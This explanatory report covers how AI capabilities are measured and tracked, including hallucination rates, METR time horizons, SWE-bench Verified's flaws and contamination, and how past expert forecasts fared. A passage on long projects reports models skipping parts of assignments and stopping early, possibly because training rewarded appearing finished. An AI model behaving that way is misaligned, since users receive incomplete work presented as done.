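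|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | At most 48% | 2–4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | About 59% | About 5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | Probably at least 68% | Probably at most 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | About 69% | 68% | About 22% |

The estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra assumes that its accuracy was at least as high as Fable 5.1's, since Artificial Analysis ranks Astra second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy. Argon's limit of 48% follows from its absence from the top three net scores. Argon therefore had a low rate but left many questions unanswered, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Carbon had the best net score of the four, 54, because its knowledge was fairly broad and it was cautious about answering.

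Memorized questions don't seem to have affected the results much. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

Companies' own figures can be very different. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within hours. It also lowered the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. A figure like 2% is comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra only if both use the same kind of questions and the same denominator.

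A high rate also doesn't prove that a model lacks self-knowledge. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. A model might have a good sense of which answers are doubtful and guess anyway, because its training rewarded guessing. Testers could check this by asking for a confidence level with each answer. A model that gave 20% confidence to answers that were right 20% of the time would have the skill, even if it still guessed when in doubt.

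### Attention, self-control and social understanding

Google DeepMind ran a contest to find tests for five neglected faculties. Burnell and Kelly announced that entrants had from March 17 to April 16, 2026, to build a test and try it on leading models, using the data-science platform Kaggle. The top two entries for each faculty would win $10,000 each, and the four best overall would win $25,000 each. The organizers planned to announce the results on June 1. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, by one entrant, describes a benchmark for executive functions.

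A month is long enough to write a test and run several models on it, but probably too short to also test a representative sample of adults, which DeepMind's protocol requires. Even a good entry would therefore need more work before it could show whether a model matches people.

Some evidence on executive functions comes from people who have given models large projects. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research describes trying to automate software and research work in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of an assignment. Models also set poor priorities, stopped before trying any serious improvements, and had to be reminded to clean up their code even though the instructions already required it.

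The researcher suspects that bad incentives in training caused some of these problems, which in a person might look like failures of planning and persistence. Those would then be failures of tendency instead of ability. Better incentives might fix a model that stops early because training rewarded it for appearing finished, but they wouldn't by themselves help one that can't keep track of what remains to be done.

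Attention is harder to isolate. A model that misses an exclusion in a footnote may have failed to notice it or failed to understand it. A tester could put the same footnote in a one-page document and a hundred-page one. If the model missed the exclusion only in the longer document, the cause wasn't a failure to understand the footnote.

For social cognition, false-belief stories test whether a model can keep its own knowledge separate from a character's, but they don't test whether it can tell that a customer is embarrassed or that a colleague's "fine" means no. Artificial Analysis has a benchmark that rates models on 30 personality traits, but it measures how models communicate, and a warm reply doesn't show that the model understood why someone was upset.

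A more direct test could use records of real negotiations. A model and a group of people would each read the first half of every record and predict the next offer from each side. The predictions would be easy to score, though the test would still miss tone of voice and facial expressions.

### How METR measures long tasks

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The horizon describes how hard the task is, not how long the model works, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes.

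METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 1/2. Solving for *t* gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*, which METR (2026) writes as *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). If *h* is 40 hours and β is 1, the model should complete 10-hour tasks 80% of the time. If β is 0.5, the 80% horizon is 2.5 hours.

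The curve describes averages, and results on individual tasks often differ from it. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly since then. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The test had so few very long tasks that the range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

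In November, METR released an update with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of such tasks has been doubling about every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier estimate fairly well, since 12 hours in February, doubling at that rate, would become about 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out.

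The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's average human times leave out people who gave up, who would presumably have needed longer. Including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

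A doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

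### Horizons for other kinds of work

METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its human testers are like new contractors, who know the field but not the company. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks.

The horizon can also be much longer than METR's. The Redwood Research author estimated in March 2026 that the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. The horizon would be far shorter at 90% reliability.

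Real requests inside AI companies appear to be harder than METR's tasks, but estimates of the difference vary widely. The Redwood author put the horizon for these requests at half or a third of METR's. Using company data and requiring 80% success, Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times too long for work at OpenAI and 41 times too long for work at Google.

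The gap is even larger when the companies' figures are compared with the most capable model of September 1. Naam estimates that model's horizon from METR's trend at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

Those minutes don't show that the models are useless for longer work. If more than a fifth of employees' requests were impossible, no model could succeed at 80% of them, however short they were. Naam discusses this objection. The 26.7 hours is also his extrapolation of METR's trend from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a measurement. Still, OpenAI has acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

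Tests of office work also show low rates of complete success. In GDP.pdf, a test from Surge AI, a model has to use information scattered across long professional documents, including tables, charts and footnotes. It gets credit for a task only if its answer meets every criterion written by experts. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2%.

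A strict rule like this suits work in which one serious mistake can ruin the result. Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule to legal assignments, giving no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. GPT-6 Astra may still have done most of the work correctly. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, or about 13 per document. If a model met each criterion independently 92% of the time, it would meet all 13 about a third of the time. Mistakes tend to cluster, so the true share of criteria met could be lower than 92%.

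### Compounding errors and corrections

If a model gets each step of a project right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the project, its chance of finishing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 95% per step, the chance is less than 1%.

A person on a long project makes mistakes too, but usually catches many of them. Suppose a model still makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs some of them before they do harm:

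| Share of mistakes repaired | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Length of project finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 steps |
| 50% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 90% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

A model that repairs half its mistakes can finish projects twice as long as it could if it repaired none. Raising the share repaired by just one percentage point, from 98% to 99%, also doubles the length. This is why Redwood Research expects each doubling to become easier than the last beyond some point. A model that always detected and repaired its mistakes would be limited only by time and money.

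Software is especially suited to repair, because a model can write tests for its program, run them and fix whatever fails. On two projects that would take people three to 30 years of work, the Redwood author's setup completed what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, after one or two hours spent writing guidance. The code was poor and the model often chose the wrong task next, but repeated testing kept these choices from ruining the projects.

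When a model can't check its work, it has to rely on judgment to spot mistakes. The Redwood author finds that models are often bad at this. Knowing what it doesn't know therefore helps a model with planning as well as factual questions, since a model that is confident in a bad plan has no reason to revise it.

The simple calculation also assumes that mistakes are random slips, which would mean a model could succeed at a failed task by trying again. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, which suggests that it lacked some skill those tasks required, and catching slips wouldn't supply that skill.

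### Original research and choosing questions

AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. A model can't have memorized a proof that nobody had found, so these results are strong evidence of originality. They also avoid the main difficulty in judging creative work, which is that people disagree about quality. A proof is either valid or not, and mathematicians already agreed that the problems were important.

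That agreement also limits what we can conclude from the proofs. People had already chosen the questions, stated them precisely and established that an answer would matter, in some cases many decades earlier. Researchers often have to do all of this before they have anything to prove, and may spend years on a question that turns out to be dull.

Companies also find it harder to train models for this part of research. According to Newsroom America's summary of the debate, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined and may take a long time to confirm.

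METR's November update included two tests of this kind of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier.

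The first test would be more informative with a human baseline. Researchers have plenty of bad ideas too, and if the same staff rejected nine out of ten proposals from experienced colleagues, a few rejected proposals from a model would mean little. The staff would also have to rate the proposals without knowing who wrote them.

The Redwood author saw a similar weakness in a research task that involved improving something already well optimized. The models made about as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding ideas and at deciding which ones deserved more time, and mostly made small adjustments. In March 2026, the author thought this kind of taste was improving much more slowly than models' ability to carry out tasks. A checklist therefore can't use skill at proving theorems as a measure of skill at choosing which ones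 to prove, and should mark the two separately.

To test fairly how well models choose research questions, evaluators could ask models and researchers to propose projects in the same field, fund a random selection from each group, and have experts judge the results without knowing which projects came from models. The projects could take years, and the models that proposed them would be obsolete by then.

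## Keeping a checklist up to date

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% between March and November 2026, so someone who updated a checklist once a year could have missed the whole change. Tests also go out of date, because questions leak, reviewers find errors and testers change the software around the models. Each mark on a checklist therefore needs a record detailed enough for later readers to judge whether the mark still holds.

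### What to record

An item, a test, a pass mark, a weight and a date are enough to calculate a score. Whoever maintains the list also needs to know the version of the test, the system and harness tested, how strong the evidence is, and what would reverse an item's mark.

A change in the version or the harness can change a score while the model stays the same. Epoch AI runs a test in which models fix real problems in published software. Its *SWE-bench Verified* reports that key models scored significantly higher when retested after a February 2026 upgrade to the harness and test environment. A reader who compared scores from before and after the upgrade might have thought the models had improved.

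Here is a complete record for one item, using Epoch AI's board-game results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Skill | Learns from practice across sessions |
| Test and version | EBR-bench as run in late 2026, comparing ten playthroughs with two |
| Pass mark | An average gain at least as large as people's, on this game and on one unrelated task |
| System and harness | Claude Fable 5.2 with notes and automatic summaries; weights fixed |
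| Date | Late 2026 |
| Result | Gain almost as large as people's on the game; no result entered for a second task |
| Mark | Passed in part |
| Strength of evidence | Limited: one game, few runs, and 13 human players from the researchers' own networks |
| What would change the mark | Down to "failed" if the gain disappears in repeat runs; up to "passed" if the system matches people on both tasks |

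Epoch AI reports gains and doesn't mark models as passing or failing, so the passing threshold, the mark and the conditions for changing that mark are only illustrations. A list maker should write down the conditions before the next results arrive, because otherwise it is too easy to find a reason to keep a mark they like.

### Untested, failed, passed in part and passed

The same item shows how the four possible marks differ:

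| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | Nobody has given the system a suitable test | Any model from before suitable tests existed |
| Failed | The system took the test and showed too little of the skill | GPT-5.5, which didn't improve over 30 playthroughs |
| Passed in part | The system met a stated part of the pass mark, or came close to it | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Passed | The system met the whole pass mark | A system that matches people's gains on both tasks |

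It is easy to confuse a skill that AI systems have failed to show in tests with one that nobody has tested. In its ratings for November 2024, the OECD wrote that no AI agent had shown incremental learning through interaction with the world, which its knowledge scale requires at level 4. That would be true whether agents had failed a test of such learning or nobody had tested them.

The way a checklist counts untested items affects the total. Suppose a system has earned 70 of the 85 points it has been tested on, and another 15 points are untested. Counting the untested items as failures gives 70%, and leaving them out gives 82%. The true total could be anywhere from 70% to 85%, so a careful list maker would publish that range.

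An entry marked "passed in part" also needs an explanation, because it can mean that a system has only some parts of a skill, performs slightly worse than people, or passes with only one harness. A developer would respond differently to each.

### Ratings from 2024 and jobs in 2026

The OECD finalized its ratings in November 2024 and published them seven months later, on June 3, 2025. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* says that the next edition will rate reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Both models came out before the ratings were published.

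On May 26, 2026, the OECD published a measure of how exposed occupations are to AI. It compares the levels an occupation requires on the nine scales with the levels AI has reached, and a smaller gap means more exposure. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) reports the results for about 900 occupations. Office and administrative jobs had an average gap of 0.8, compared with 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for legal work and 6.4 for community and social services.

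If the measure uses the November 2024 ratings, its description of "current" AI was already 18 months old when it came out. The leading models improved by about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index in this period, or 21 points in 18 months, which is about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

A made-up job shows what such a delay can do. Suppose that the job requires level 3 on four scales, and that a simple index adds up the levels by which AI falls short:

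| Scale | Job requires | AI in November 2024 | AI after an imaginary update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Social interaction | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total gap** | | **3** | **1** |

The job hasn't changed, but it now looks much more exposed. According to InvestmentNews, if AI's cognitive abilities advanced by one level, high exposure would extend to computing, mathematics, business, finance and parts of management. Old ratings would therefore mislead people in those fields the most. They would matter less to billing clerks and data entry workers, whose gap is already at or near zero.

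Economists have had the same problem with an earlier measure. In 2023 a team led by OpenAI estimated how many tasks in each American occupation people could do in half the time with a language model's help. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that policy research still relies on these estimates, which describe GPT-4. The best models have since risen by about 33 points on Epoch AI's index. The paper calculates this as a 26% improvement, but the percentage means little because the index has no natural zero.

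Repeating the old measurement with newer models doesn't entirely solve the problem. According to Lund and colleagues, Yin and colleagues had three newer models apply the 2023 scoring rules and found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure. Part of any apparent change could therefore come from the model doing the rating. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) required explicit evidence for each rating and classed more tasks as unexposed than GPT-4 had in 2023, so the stricter method affected that category more than three years of AI progress did.

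### The OECD's planned updates

The OECD planned a regular cycle of updates, beginning in early 2026. Its staff would collect new results on the tests linked to the scales, look for new tests and revise the ratings, and its network of AI researchers and psychologists would check them. It also planned three additions:

- From 2026, a panel of experts would answer monthly questions about abilities that public tests don't cover.
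- Expert groups would study research plans to anticipate breakthroughs, also starting in 2026.
- A workshop in 2026 would choose the levels that most need new tests or competitions, and development would begin in 2027.

In early 2026 the team asked outside researchers for evidence. Futurium's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a notice on a European Commission website, lists keeping the indicators up to date as one of the team's two priorities for the year.

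The monthly survey is probably the most useful of these plans, because AI can change a lot between yearly editions. But expert opinion is different from a test result, so each rating should be labeled to show which of the two it is based on.

The OECD argues that its scales can stay the same while the ratings change, because human abilities are fairly fixed. But the scales' levels are less permanent than the abilities, because experts based them on what AI could and couldn't do in 2024.

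### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the coding test that Epoch AI runs, has 500 problems from 12 public software projects. A model gets a description of a problem and has to change the program so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three checking each one, to remove faulty ones.

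OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced on February 23 that OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions. One test, for example, required a function named "get_annotation," a name the problem description never mentioned. Another problem's description covered one bug, but its hidden tests checked for fixes to three.

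About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. If no model could fairly solve any of the 82, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only slightly above the record.

OpenAI also found contamination when it used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. Each model could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the wording for at least some problems. Gemini could do this when given only a problem's identification number.

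The two faults make each other worse. A model that has never seen the original fix is unlikely to guess an arbitrary function name, but one that remembers the fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning used knowledge of the software's later release notes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore mainly show that a model has seen more of the answers.

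Some earlier scores are still useful. OpenAI says the test gave a strong signal of progress at first, and contamination is unlikely to explain all of the improvement since. A checklist should keep the old marks with a warning and stop using the test for new ones. If it has no other test for the item, the next system's mark should be "untested."

Epoch AI similarly labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still publishes its own results, with a dated log of changes. The February upgrade became version 2.0.0, and the main graph leaves out earlier results. By March 6, three smaller changes had followed, each with its own version number and a note that it shouldn't affect scores.

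OpenAI now recommends a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

### The dispute over moving goalposts

Some people object when list makers replace items that AI has passed with harder ones, because if they always do this, no system can ever finish the list. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) describes a similar habit in AI research, where people treat success on fixed tasks as approaching intelligence "but never quite reaching intelligence."

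The objection is strongest when the pass mark rises. Suppose a list requires a system to match the median adult, and its maker raises the standard to the best expert as soon as a system succeeds. The new standard may be useful, but the system met the original one.

The other side replies that a test is only evidence of a skill, and that a test is poor if a system can pass it without having the skill. The original IntPhys test is a good example, since V-JEPA passed it almost perfectly before failing a more realistic version. Replacing the test corrected a mistake about V-JEPA but didn't change the checklist item, which is understanding what is physically possible.

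François Chollet goes further and includes replacing tests in the definition of AGI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) quotes his view that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This answers the objection that the target is unreachable, since people could eventually fail to find new tests.

But the search could fail because the test writers ran out of ideas or money. It could also go on for years, turning up oddities that hardly matter outside a test. The definition would be easier to apply if its supporters decided in advance how much effort to put into the search. They might, for instance, give ten independent teams six months to find a task that nine out of ten adults can do and the system can't.

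*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* doubts that more evidence alone will end such disputes, because calling something intelligent is partly a judgment of its worth. It adds that announcing AGI can affect company valuations, regulation and contracts. It therefore proposes that every definition come with a statement of who wrote it, who stands to gain, who certifies the results, who checks them externally and who may revise the definition.

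### Rules for changing a list

Both sides have a good case against some changes. A list maker could respect both by following a few rules:

1. Date each edition and never change its items or pass marks. A system that has met the 2025 edition keeps that achievement, even if the 2027 edition asks for more.
2. Put new items and higher pass marks only in a new edition, and publish each system's results on both the old and the new one.
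3. Replace a test within an edition only because of a fault in the test, such as leaked questions or wrong answers, and show that the reference group of people can pass the new one. Saturation is a good reason to add a harder test for ranking systems, but not to take away a pass.
4. When a test changes, run some of the same systems on both versions.
5. Publish every change with its date, its reason, the marks it affects and the name of whoever approved it.

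The fourth rule lets readers tell progress apart from the effect of changing the test. Suppose model A scores 80% on the old version and 60% on the new one, and a later model, B, scores 70% on the new one. Without A's score on the new version, B would look worse than A.

A frozen edition still needs new questions from time to time, because companies would eventually train on the old ones. The list maker can write them for the same skill and give the old and new sets to the same group of people to check that they are equally hard.

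Retesting is expensive, which is why ARC Prize did not update some older scores when it changed its prompt. Retesting only key models, as Epoch AI does, is a reasonable compromise. The best time to retest is as soon as a test changes, because companies withdraw old models and outsiders can't test them after that.

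## Whether the items fell when forecast

Over the past decade, forecasters have predicted when AI would reach various milestones, and many of those dates have now passed. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led the three surveys of AI researchers that provide the longest record of such forecasts.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. The survey listed 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and winning the World Series of Poker, and put each one to a few dozen of them. The team repeated the tasks in 2022 with 738 researchers (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers added seven tasks and collected about 250 estimates for each task (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors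 on the Future of AI*, 2024).

The researchers had to say when each task would be "feasible," meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Half of them gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as ten years ahead. The two ways of asking produce different forecasts, though they should produce the same one. In 2023, researchers who gave years saw a 50% chance that within 17 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The other group's answers implied 34 years.

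To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three estimates, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment. The method can change whether an item counts as having fallen when forecast. In 2016, researchers who gave years typically expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in seven years, or by 2023, but the averaged curves give 2026.

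### Ten tasks and their dates

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with what had happened by 2023. For those two surveys, the table uses his forecast years, which are the typical answers of researchers who gave years. The 2023 forecasts come from averaged curves, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Task | 2016 forecast | Later forecasts | Year achieved |
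|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 (in 2022) | 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 (in 2022) | 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as people | 2026 | 2027 (in 2022) | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2023 | 2025 (in 2022) | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 (in 2022) | 2026 at the latest |
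| Routinely choose and prove theorems worthy of a top journal | 2066 | 2037 (in 2022), 2045 (in 2023) | 2026, in part |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | Not on the list | 2050 (in 2023) | 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a store employee | 2021–22 | 2027 (in 2022) | Not yet |
| Assemble any LEGO set from the instructions | 2026 | 2027 (in 2022) | Not yet |
| Install the wiring in a new house | Not on the list | 2040 (in 2023) | Not yet |

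"Not yet" means that no public result clearly meets the whole description. The Putnam date is an inference. AI systems that got perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and settled open problems could surely match the best Putnam students, which is enough for a task to count as feasible.

Mathematics produced by far the largest errors. In 2023, the researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem, but it took three. They also expected AI to produce publishable theorems five years earlier than that, but the open problem came first. The theorem item requires AI to choose what to prove, which it still does poorly, whereas people can supply the list of problems for the other item.

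The table contains little evidence that physical tasks fall late, though mental ones do seem to fall early. Only three of the 32 tasks in 2016 were physical: the laundry, the LEGO sets and a five-kilometer race in which a two-legged robot has to beat the fastest human runners. The researchers expected AI to manage the LEGO and the race in 2026, so laundry was the only physical task overdue when Alexander graded the list. Four mental tasks were also overdue: handling phone banking as well as a human operator, beating the best players at StarCraft II, beating the best at Angry Birds, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice.

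In February 2023, Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* found that AI had progressed faster than forecast in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The game milestones may have been late partly because companies lost interest in games. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than people in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, so a leading lab could quite possibly build an Angry Birds champion now if it wanted to.

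### How the wording changes the count

Rethink Priorities judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, with a 90% range of 7 to 15. Much of this uncertainty comes from the wording, because nobody outside a lab can tell what the lab could have done in a year. The analysis therefore counted only public successes, which probably makes its total too low. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a different survey, from 2019, that avoided this problem by asking when each milestone would be "achieved and made public."

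A single phrase in a task's wording can also affect the verdict. The StarCraft task requires a system to play from video of the screen, so a program that reads the game's data directly doesn't qualify. After readers objected to some of its verdicts, Rethink Priorities changed those on StarCraft and on explaining moves in computer games.

The history essay has to earn "high grades," which depends on the teacher. Rethink Priorities judged the item unmet, while Alexander counted it as achieved in 2023. One history teacher gave a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. The forecast of 2023 therefore looks exactly right only if one accepts Alexander's judgment and uses the typical answer instead of the averaged curve.

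### Whether the forecasts were calibrated

A forecaster is calibrated if events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A simple check is to compare the sum of the probabilities with the number of successes. Ten tasks with a 30% chance each, for example, should produce about three successes. Rethink Priorities estimated that the 2016 answers implied about nine successes by February 2023, and it counted ten.

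A forecaster can correctly predict how many tasks AI will master without knowing which ones. The Brier score reflects both kinds of accuracy. It averages the squared differences between each task's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. The 2016 researchers scored 0.21. They evidently judged the overall pace of progress well, since they would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task to take two-thirds as long.

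The researchers were worse at predicting which tasks would fall first. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that actually fell, would also have scored 0.21, although nobody knew that share in advance. Randomly shuffling the researchers' dates gave a worse score, 0.31, so they did have some idea of the order. Rethink Priorities also rounded the researchers' probabilities down to the nearest figure they had given, which made their score somewhat worse than it should have been.

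The 2022 survey's forecasts were much less accurate. Alexander found that nine tasks had fallen earlier than respondents expected and none later, and that eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% range. Some had fallen before the survey began. The poker program Pluribus beat champions in 2019, but the typical forecast in 2022 was that AI would need until 2027 to do so. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, could do five more tasks that respondents had expected to take four to ten years. The order in which respondents expected tasks to fall was barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

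Alexander suspects that many respondents weren't predicting from a model of AI progress. They may have chosen a wait that sounded right for a task of medium difficulty, such as six years, whatever the current date. If so, the predicted dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The median shift was three years, halfway between that and the zero shift expected if the researchers had fixed dates in mind. If Alexander is right, the researchers of 2016 did well partly because progress happened to match a wait that sounded reasonable.

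### The 2022 tournament and a lost bet

People with a record of good forecasts also underestimated AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects and others were superforecasters, who had an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* checks the 38 questions, out of 172, that came due first. Four concerned AI tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the Mathematical Olympiad.

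| What happened | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The tournament's participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly. The institute also found no link between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so a good record on these questions is little help in deciding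 whose distant forecasts to trust.

Also in 2022, the AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon. They listed events that they thought unlikely before 2026, including:

- more than 80% on every subject in MMLU
- more than 90% on MATH without a calculator
- an Olympiad gold medal
- a robot that washes dishes, unloads an ordinary dishwasher and puts the dishes away, nearly as fast as a person and without breaking any

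Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both at least two years before the deadline. They conceded because they had changed their minds, not because of a final count of the items. AI met the Olympiad item by the deadline but almost certainly not the dish-washing item, since language models could still barely load a dishwasher in simulation in late 2026.

### Why items fall together

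Items on an AI checklist share causes. ChatGPT, for example, could do five of the survey's tasks on the day it came out. A forecaster who gets many items wrong in the same direction may therefore have made only one mistake.

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of ten items a 50% chance. If the items are independent, the chance that eight or more will fall is only about 5%. If a single breakthrough decides all ten, either all or none will fall, and the forecaster will seem badly wrong in both cases.

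The number of independent items that would carry about as much information as a list of *n* correlated ones is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where *r* is the average correlation between items. Ten items with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the 32 survey tasks would be worth about three. The success of the 2016 survey and the failure of the 2022 survey are therefore much weaker evidence than 32 separate results each would be.

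This reasoning also applies to the tournament. The same advances in language models raised all four AI scores, so the superforecasters' probabilities could have implied a chance as high as 2.3%, their figure for the Olympiad alone, that all four results would happen. If the results had been independent, the implied chance would have been about 1 in 32,000, which would be overwhelming evidence against their judgment. They seriously underestimated how fast language models would improve, but that may have been their only serious error.

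### Too fast in 2025

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made the opposite mistake and predicted faster progress in its first year than occurred. It describes how AI might progress from 2025 through 2027 and includes many specific figures. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual pace of progress on each figure with the predicted pace, so 50% means half the predicted progress. The overall pace was about 65%. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, including that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

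The authors got the 65% by averaging within each category first, because seven of the 15 figures concerned computing power. Averaging the 15 figures directly gives 75%. A mistake in a published graph also affected one comparison. METR's time horizon at 80% reliability grew at 104% of the pace that the authors' model implied, but at 66% of the pace that the graph showed.

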